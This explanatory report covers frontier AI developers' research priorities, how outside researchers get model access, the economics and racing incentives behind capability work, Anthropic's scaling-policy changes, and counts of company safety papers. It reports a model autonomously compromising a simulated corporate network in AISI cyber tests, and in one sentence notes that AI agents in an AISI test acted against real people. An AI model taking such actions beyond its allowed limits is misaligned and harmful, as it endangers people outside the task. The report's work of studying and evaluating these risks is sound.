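# What frontier AI developers choose to research, and how outsiders get access to models and compute

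## Kinds of research and kinds of access

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies put most of their research effort into more capable models and products that people will pay for. They put much less into studying which laws should apply to AI or how advanced AI may change the world. This raises the question of who studies the subjects that AI companies have little reason to study, and with what tools.

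Outside researchers are people who study AI, or use it for research, without working for the developer of the model. Most work in universities, non-profits or government institutes, and a few work alone. Nearly all of them depend on the developers, because a developer usually keeps a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it processes text) on its own servers and decides who may send the model questions, who may look inside it, and when. How much this matters depends on what the researcher is trying to find out.

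### Five kinds of research

Capability research is meant to help models do more, or do the same things more cheaply. One ongoing question is how much a model improves as its developer makes it larger.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) defines alignment research as work that brings a system closer to its users' preferences and makes it more honest, more helpful and less toxic. One researcher interviewed for the paper was studying how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects behaviour that nobody trained for. RLHF pushes a model towards the answers human raters prefer.

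Evaluation research develops and tests ways to measure what models can do and how safe they are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber skills. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

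Governance research deals with the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that should apply to AI. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign up must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, which leaves open what access evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, one for each meaning.

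Strategy research, or macrostrategy, is the study of how advanced AI may change the world and which problems deserve priority. Typical questions are how an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI progress, might play out, and who should control resources in space if civilisation expands there. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that "probably only dozens" of people do such work on AI full time. The guess comes from a group that wants more people to enter the field, but there are other signs that the field is small. The guide names only eleven organisations where people might do this work, and several of them do it on the side. Two institutes that once did a good deal of it, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed.

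These kinds of research overlap. Redwood Research works mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems but also publishes on strategy, and AISI runs technical tests so that governments can make better rules. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately broad list of outside groups and their work. It lists METR, Apollo and AISI as evaluating risks, Epoch as tracking capabilities, and Redwood and FAR.ai as developing safety techniques for developers to adopt. It puts Forethought and ACS under a separate heading, for groups that want to improve the future by some route other than AI safety.

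### Studying a model and using one

Researchers may want a model either to study it or to have it help with their work. Studying a model can mean examining how it behaves, what its weights encode, or its internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a particular text). A model can also read papers, write code or work through an argument for a researcher, on a subject that may have nothing to do with the model itself. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* made this distinction and thought the two uses were about equally important. They also thought that people who study models need fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and access to internals much more than people who use them for other work.

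When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI evaluated whether the model could break into computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In a cyber range, it starts with a foothold in a simulated network and must carry out a long chain of steps. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a mock corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May, Mythos Preview had completed the same takeover in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's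 GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six. The tests are therefore good evidence that the model can do this, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. More attempts would use more tokens, the word fragments by which developers measure use. Results also depend on the token budget for each attempt. On a separate suite of cyber tasks, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, and its researchers said that without the cap, success rates would rise too high for them to estimate the model's limits reliably. The simulated network in the April test also had no active defenders or security monitoring, which further limits what the result means.

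Tests like these only require the evaluator to see the model's inputs and outputs, but a version that does not refuse helps a great deal. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released model (refusal training, and filters on what users send and receive) can hide what the model is able to do, and that rate limits can leave an evaluator with too few runs for sound statistics. As a result, evaluators may miss a dangerous capability that the model has. They also need a secure place to work. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and that it has since resumed most evaluation.

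A strategy researcher who wants to know how governments might react if one company automated its own AI research could use models as research tools rather than as the subject of study. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a proposed tool for this kind of work. The researcher would describe the scenario and a possible intervention, and the system would identify the main actors and forces, researching them where necessary. To simulate what happens next, a model would decide what each actor does, and a "game master" model would judge the results. After hundreds of runs, another automated process would look for patterns and report the likely outcomes and the factors that determined them.

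Suppose the researcher does 300 runs of 20 steps each, with eight actors and a game master each taking a turn at every step. That makes 54,000 calls to the model, or 270 million tokens at 5,000 tokens a call. Forty literature reviews beforehand, on topics such as export controls and past arms races, might take half a million tokens each and add another 20 million. The total is about what 116 of AISI's cyber tasks would use if each ran to its token cap. Nobody could do this by typing into a chat window, but the researcher doesn't need the weights and probably doesn't need fine-tuning.

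Forethought thinks a basic version is already achievable, but concedes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that systematic bias in the game master would affect every run. Because of that shared bias, 300 runs under one game master are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. If the game master's judgement is the weak point, a researcher would usually do better to use the best available model than to do extra runs with a worse one.

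The word "access" causes confusion because people use it for both permission to test a model and permission to use it for their own research. An organisation can have one without the other. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, which could mean either (see *Model access for third parties*).

### The forms of access, from least to most

| Form of access | What it lets a researcher do |
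|---|---|
| Chat account | Put questions to a released model by hand and read the answers |
| API credits | Send requests automatically and in bulk through the model's programming interface (API), on prepaid terms |
| Early access | Test or use a model before its general release |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data and see how its behaviour changes |
| Model without safeguards | Find out what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse |
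| Activations or weights | Look inside the model as it processes text, and alter parts of it |
| Employee-level access | Work with internal models, documents and staff on terms close to an employee's |

An API is more useful for research than a chat account because a program can repeat an experiment exactly and keep a record. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), outside researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write the weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. They sent both models identical messages, gave them no tools, and saved every request and response word for word. Public APIs were enough for this work, although the researchers lowered Claude's output limit in the late turns of one session to stay within a cost cap.

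Early access depends on goodwill, and sometimes on politics. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express reported that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, AISI had published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Early access can also be brief. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

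The order in the table is approximate. Charnock and colleagues rank a helpful-only model, one that follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones, below fine-tuning because its user still sees only outputs. The table ranks it above fine-tuning because developers have been less willing to provide it. Ordinary customers could fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, whereas commenters on *Model access for third parties* recall that companies do not give out helpful-only models freely. Credits let outsiders use a model more and early access gives them more time with it, but neither lets them see deeper into it.

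The developer's own risk rises sharply when outsiders get access to activations and weights. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal details of its architecture, and an outsider with enough access to the internals might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain much of this risk by having researchers work on site or query the internals through an API, which keeps the weights on the company's servers. Researchers who cannot get either kind of access can use open-weight models and accept the lag that AISI measured.

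Charnock and colleagues also treat information separately from access to the model, meaning what the developer discloses about its training data, internal test results and safeguards. For much governance research, this information is probably more valuable than model access. Someone who wants to know whether a company follows its own safety rules will learn more from its internal reports than from API calls.

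*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented, with companies setting terms ad hoc for different parties. One consequence is the model access gap, the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can.

### What researchers needed in 2023

In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager published an early attempt to find out what access researchers need. Their account of what the APIs offered is now out of date, but the method and the main finding are still useful.

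They began by sorting access into five categories. Sampling means sending a prompt and reading the output, ideally with the probabilities the model assigned to it. Fine-tuning means further training. Inspecting means looking at weights, activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make to the weights). Modifying means changing the internals while the model runs, for example switching off one component to see what it contributes. The fifth, "meta," covers everything around the model: training data, snapshots from earlier in training, information about architecture, and families of related models that differ in size or fine-tuning.

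Next they collected 66 safety papers and recorded how each team got access to the model it studied. Besides alignment and evaluation, the sample covers interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works internally, and robustness, which tries to make models withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions.

| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
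| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. The reason is fairly clear from their methods, since almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and interpretability papers worked with the model's internals more often than any other kind. Evaluators could work with only prompts and outputs. Affiliation also made a large difference. Of 37 papers from private firms, 26 used a model the firm had built, compared with one of 18 from academics.

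These counts will overstate how much safety research happens on in-house models, because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five organisations, three of them frontier developers, and then added papers that cited those. The counts also cover only published papers, so they miss projects that people gave up because they lacked access.

The interviews partly fill that gap. Bucknall and Trager spoke to 12 AI researchers, and seven of them, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. One recalled "entire projects that we might have done" at an academic lab. Eight complained that they lacked basic information about the available models. In one example from the paper, a writer published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed its developer had used RLHF, then learned from credible sources that it had not. Interpretability researchers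 wanted nearly everything, up to full access to the code, while people who worked on evaluations said that they could still do plenty of useful work by sending prompts in bulk.

Bucknall and Trager's main finding was that the access required varies greatly between research areas, so a developer cannot serve everyone with one standard package. They recommended a dedicated "research API" that offers output probabilities, fine-tuning, model families, better documentation, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat an experiment. They left out access to model internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that use it were still immature. They also suggested that developers reserve riskier permissions for researchers who had earned more trust. They admitted that somebody would then have to decide who counts as trusted and what counts as research, and raised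 the possibility of a board independent of the company's own research.

The study covers four technical fields but not governance or strategy research. It examines what people need to study models, not what they need to use them on other problems. In an interview, a doctoral student who worked on evaluations said that, without credits from OpenAI, experiments large enough for statistical significance could get "pretty expensive". A strategy researcher who had to make 54,000 calls would have the same problem.

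## Why commercial developers favour capability research

A frontier developer could easily afford those 54,000 calls, and its staff already have access to the best models. Yet developers leave most strategy research to outsiders. The most likely reason is that a company weighs a project's cost against what it will earn from the project, and much of the research that would help everyone else would earn the company very little.

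### What a developer can sell

Compute is a developer's most visible constraint. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, that the company has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. It will also pay SpaceXAI, a competitor that rents out compute, up to $120.5 billion under contracts running into 2029. Once all the capacity is running, the SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion over six months, which is more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

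Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. But revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed. The company therefore warns investors that slower growth could strain its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Sales of other work have to cover the cost of any GPU time that researchers use on work no customer will buy.

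Skilled staff are scarce too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic expanded its safety work in late 2026, it took people mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

Scarcity explains less about strategy research, which needs few GPUs and can draw on economists, historians and lawyers who wouldn't otherwise be training models. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. If 80,000 Hours is right that only dozens of people work on AI strategy full time, that is enough to hire all of them.

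Commercial developers favour capability research largely because they can earn money from it. A better coding model brings in subscriptions and API fees, and the developer can keep the weights secret so that competitors cannot copy it. A study of how governments should respond if a company automates its own AI research is useful only if officials, journalists and other companies read it. Once it is public, the developer cannot charge for it, and competitors benefit as much as the company that paid for it, which economists call a spillover.

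### A worked example

Suppose a firm can take on only one project this year, either a better coding model (Project A) or the public study for governments (Project B). The figures are invented, and the value to society includes the firm's own return.

| | Cost | Return to the firm | Value to society | Firm's gain after cost | Society's gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 180 | 200 | 80 | 100 |
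| Project B | 100 | 20 | 500 | −80 | 400 |

The firm chooses A, although B is worth four times as much to society after costs. To get the firm to switch, a funder must pay it more than 160, to cover the loss of 80 on B and replace the 80 it would have made on A. If the firm had the capacity to do both projects, a subsidy above 80 would be enough.

An outsider who wants to do B for its own sake has no Project A to give up and doesn't need a profit, so a grant of 100 covers the cost. But if an older model and tight rate limits halve what the outsider gets done per dollar, B costs 200, and the funder would spend less by paying the firm 160. The two options cost the same when poor access cuts the outsider's productivity to 62.5% of its normal level (100 / 0.625 = 160).

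The value of A matters as well as the funder's costs, because the firm still does A when an outsider does B. Society then gains 500 after costs if the outsider has good access and 400 if access is poor. It also gains 400 if the firm drops A to do B. Good access is therefore worth 100 on this one project, and is worth providing if it costs the developer less than that.

This assumes that the firm cares only about money and can predict its returns, that the outsider is as skilled as the firm's staff, and that the funder can tell whether the firm did Project B. The last condition is hard to meet, since a firm could take the subsidy and relabel some of Project A as Project B. The example also assumes that Project A harms nobody. If the new model did 150 of damage to other people, Project A would leave society 50 worse off, and the firm would still choose it.

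The 500 is the figure most open to dispute. Nobody can measure the value of strategy research well, and plenty of it may be worth nothing. If B is worth 50, the firm is right to skip it, and nobody else should pay for it either.

### Adding a competitor

The example also leaves out rivals, who may win customers while a firm is busy with something else. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses a standard problem from game theory to describe the developers' position. Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. The table below shows this for two firms, again with invented profits. Each cell gives Firm 1's profit and then Firm 2's.

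| | Firm 2 slows down | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 slows down | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| Firm 1 races | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

Each firm makes 20 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and make 30 each. If neither raced, each would make 60. A fine of more than 20 for racing would stop both firms from racing, leaving each 30 better off, and neither would pay the fine. A company can therefore race and, without hypocrisy, ask for a law against racing.

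In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They write that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

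The signatories know these companies from the inside, so their statement is good evidence that people there feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence that it would be ruinous for one company to slow down alone. That belief is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, and according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

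The table also covers only one round, whereas real firms can watch each other and respond. Suppose both have slowed down, and each will race permanently if it catches the other racing. A firm that cheats by racing makes 80 once and 30 in every later round, instead of 60 in every round. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values a profit in the next round at 40% or more of the same profit today. If cheating takes two rounds to detect, the threshold rises to about 63%.

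The economists Fudenberg and Koh study a richer model in which every firm wants all of them to stop but doesn't want to stop first. Racing always ends if firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped, but it can continue forever if they learn too slowly. They also find that when firms suspect a rival may never stop, fast monitoring has the drawback of making it more attractive to wait for the rival to stop first.

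Competitors may not be free to settle this by contract. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of US antitrust law may deter developers from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. Felstead (2026) raises the same problem in Lawfare for a coordinated pause in AI development, which Anthropic suggested in June 2026.

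### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise.

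Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an argument close to the payoff table. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In terms of the table, Anthropic promises to slow down when Firm 2 is far behind or has already made itself safe.

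The change was smaller than it looked, because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same danger threshold. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will treat it as an excuse. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

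Competition was plainly an important reason for Anthropic's new policy, though not the only one. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that no single company could meet the strictest security standard.

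Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had nevertheless pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed for pauses outside the situations it lists.

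A firm that cared only about the profits in the table would not do this. The delay may have cost less than the table implies, or Anthropic's leaders may care about other things. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem alarmed. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

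The six-week delay counts against the view that competition rules out any voluntary slowdown. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But the delay is short, and Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether. He has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts 14 days. Competition seems to limit how long a company will slow down by itself more than whether it will slow down at all.

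### Pressures towards safety

How profitable safety is for a developer depends partly on who its customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, examines how AI companies might earn money and what that would mean for national security. It covers four markets and draws on dozens of confidential interviews with people in industry, government and civil society.

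CNAS expects government and business customers to be relatively cautious, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety and security. Consumers often know less about the risks of the products they use, and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought them. The fourth market is a company's own use of its models, which outsiders can barely see and governments will find hard to manage. These problems matter more if developers come to depend on AI that does AI research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus makes automated AI research the core of its business plan. If he is right, customers will put little pressure on developers in an area where the risks may be severe.

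CNAS recommends that governments require more disclosure, clarify who is liable for harm, support AI insurance and use their own purchasing to reward safe products. Each measure would make developers bear more of the losses that now fall on others. CNAS presents its scenarios as possibilities and does not claim that a particular market structure would be safer.

Developers already face some legal pressure. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, so each company needs people to assess those risks. Developers also have to consider lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models.

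Reputation is a more complicated incentive. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic warning that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. If so, a careful company pays the full cost of its precautions while part of the benefit spills over to its competitors, and it can still suffer for their mistakes. Companies will then spend too little on safety.

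In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" but thinks recruitment works strongly against it. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but there is some independent evidence that developers copy each other. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. A company can also lose the reputation that attracts recruits, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic.

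Founders can also want something besides profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. So Anthropic's leaders could choose Project B without a subsidy and probably keep their jobs.

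Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly when it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A founder who believes this has a public-spirited reason to put most of the company's compute into capability research.

### Why strategy research benefits least

Suppose the firm in the worked example can also choose Project C, alignment work that makes its coding model follow instructions more reliably. C costs 100, returns 150 because businesses pay for reliability, and is worth 300 to society. The firm gains 50 from C, only 30 less than from A. If legal risk, regulation and recruitment together made safety work worth an extra 40 to the firm, its gain from C would rise to 90, and it would choose C over A. Even with the same extra 40, the firm would lose 40 on B, which would leave B 120 behind A.

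Even that is probably generous to B. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, and regulators may ask for test results, but a developer faces no legal risk for not publishing a paper on who should control resources in space. Alignment and testing also produce results that managers can measure within weeks, while long-range forecasts do not.

Some research could leave its sponsor worse off. A good study might conclude that governments should slow frontier developers down or take some decisions away from them. If Project B cost the firm 20 in lost business instead of earning it 20, the subsidy would have to be above 200.

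Anthropic's recent choices mostly fit this pattern. The staff it moved in November went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. When it introduced its new safety roadmap in February, it gave five example goals. Four concerned security, testing, model behaviour and internal monitoring, and the fifth was a plan for regulations that become stricter as risks increase. It has also committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects, according to Hindustan Times. That is a lot for social research, but only about two days' spending on the SpaceXAI contracts at their full rate.

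These exceptions suggest that governance research has better prospects inside a company than strategy research. Developers have to follow laws and want to influence them, so they have a reason to study rules that affect their business. They have less reason to study whether companies like theirs should exist in their present form, or to publish the answer. If this explanation is right, we would expect developers to publish plenty on alignment and testing but little on strategy, and to struggle to keep in-house strategy teams.

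## What developers publish and what they leave out

Developers have published a lot on alignment and testing but little on what happens once people start using their products, which fits the first half of that prediction. The second half, about strategy, is harder to check because most counts of AI papers leave out strategy research.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what five companies and six American universities published about generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

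The team searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", then added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 papers. They kept the papers that contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", which were about half. An OpenAI model then used the titles and abstracts to pick out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The model also assigned each of these to one of eight categories.

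Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 generative AI papers of all kinds and the universities published 3,578. About 16% of the company papers are about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the university papers. Strauss and colleagues' complaint is about which safety questions the companies pick.

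Other researchers cite company papers far more often than university papers, on average 78 times each compared with 22. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, has 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. Among papers on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of ranking among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

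A few famous papers have a large effect on these totals. The dataset lacks the main version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Citations also measure attention more than quality, and people who build on a company's model often cite the paper that introduced it.

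### Before and after release

Company safety research is concentrated in two of the eight categories, alignment and testing, and both grew quickly over the period. Companies consistently gave low priority to policy and governance, and to the risks of products already in use. Strauss and colleagues treat alignment and most testing as "pre-deployment" research, meaning work on a model before customers have it, but the distinction is blurry. When they used two AI models to classify the testing papers, the models classified between 15% and 35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems and left many unclassified.

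Company research on ethics and bias has declined. This research looks for systematic errors that follow race, gender, income or language, for example when a model helps to screen job applicants. One paper concludes that only academics now give the subject real attention, and suggests that companies have come to see bias as a flaw in a model's personality that they can fix before release. If so, some of the decline may be due to work being classified differently. A company paper that tests a model for bias could be counted as testing, and one that trains the bias away could be counted as alignment.

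Of all the generative AI papers in the study, not just those on safety, only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes areas of deployment, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas and found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. The table gives the counts and rates by area. Some papers fall into more than one area.

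| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

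Universities publish much more than companies on medicine, misinformation and finance, perhaps partly because they have medical and business schools. Companies publish on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, at about twice the universities' rate. This fits the incentive argument, since customers will pay for accurate models. Neither group publishes much on how models affect users' behaviour. None of the 22 papers on this topic covers addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although the chatbot company Character.ai already faced lawsuits over bots that were allegedly addictive by design.

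The 4% figure is rough. The search terms for medicine include "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper on diagnosis that mentions only patients. It also counts too many papers in some areas. Only 18% of the finance papers are about safety, and a paper on using a model to summarise company accounts would be counted. The gap between 4% and 6% is also small. Universities hardly study these areas either, though they have no products to protect. A shortage of data may be one reason, and the study recommends giving outsiders access to records of how deployed systems behave.

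### Two meanings of "governance research"

Strauss and colleagues call all 1,178 papers "AI governance research", by which they mean technical and applied work on making AI safe and reliable, including interpretability. Research on laws and institutions is a much smaller subject, and their "policy and governance" category is the closest match. Companies gave that category low priority, which is the most relevant finding here. The 4% figure is a poor measure of research on institutions because it can include papers on topics such as hallucinations in hospital software.

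The study has no category for strategy research. A DeepMind or university paper on how governments might handle an intelligence explosion would enter the dataset only if its title or abstract mentioned language models or something similar. It would then have to pass a filter for safety research. The sample of universities also leaves out Oxford, the home of the Future of Humanity Institute. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that companies publish little governance research in the narrow sense, but it provides almost no evidence about strategy research.

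### An earlier count of technical safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an earlier, narrower study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It examines which kinds of technical safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were doing, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid paying for the same work twice. It leaves out governance and strategy, as well as work on systems already in use.

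First they drew up 11 research areas from published agendas and expert advice. They then looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the companies' websites, and searched the titles of preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies. They read the titles and abstracts and put each of the 80 relevant papers into the area that fitted best. The table's last column summarises how they expected company interest to develop.

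| Area | Papers | Expected interest |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on people's preferences | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining behaviour from a model's internals | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Stays high |
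| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | Stays low |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms: building models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Stays low |
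| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays low |
| Control: keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | Rises somewhat |

These expectations rest on three incentives: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. All three favor work on human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce output that the law may prohibit, and much more helpful. The incentives weigh against research on model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models. Publicity about them could alarm people and encourage regulation. The research could also create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it knew about a flaw.

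Interpretability matches the incentives less closely. It had the second-highest number of papers, although Delaney and colleagues expected it to do little for a company's reputation with most customers and to bring only indirect commercial benefits. Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this. They otherwise left company values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell how values would translate into research priorities. The same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the match between counts and incentives is weaker evidence than it looks.

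Outsiders may also need to work on subjects with a high count. A developer that designs its own safety evaluations, for example, has a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support work on evaluations regardless of how much the companies do.

The paper counts are uncertain. IAPS's web page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gave a total of 61 papers, but the corrected paper, finished after the team found errors in its code, has 80. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team said that it missed about half of his team's output for the period. He also noted that it counted Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" but not DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Delaney replied that the missing papers weren't linked from DeepMind's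 website and didn't have the right keywords in their titles, and that the study accepted each company's own view of what counts as a paper.

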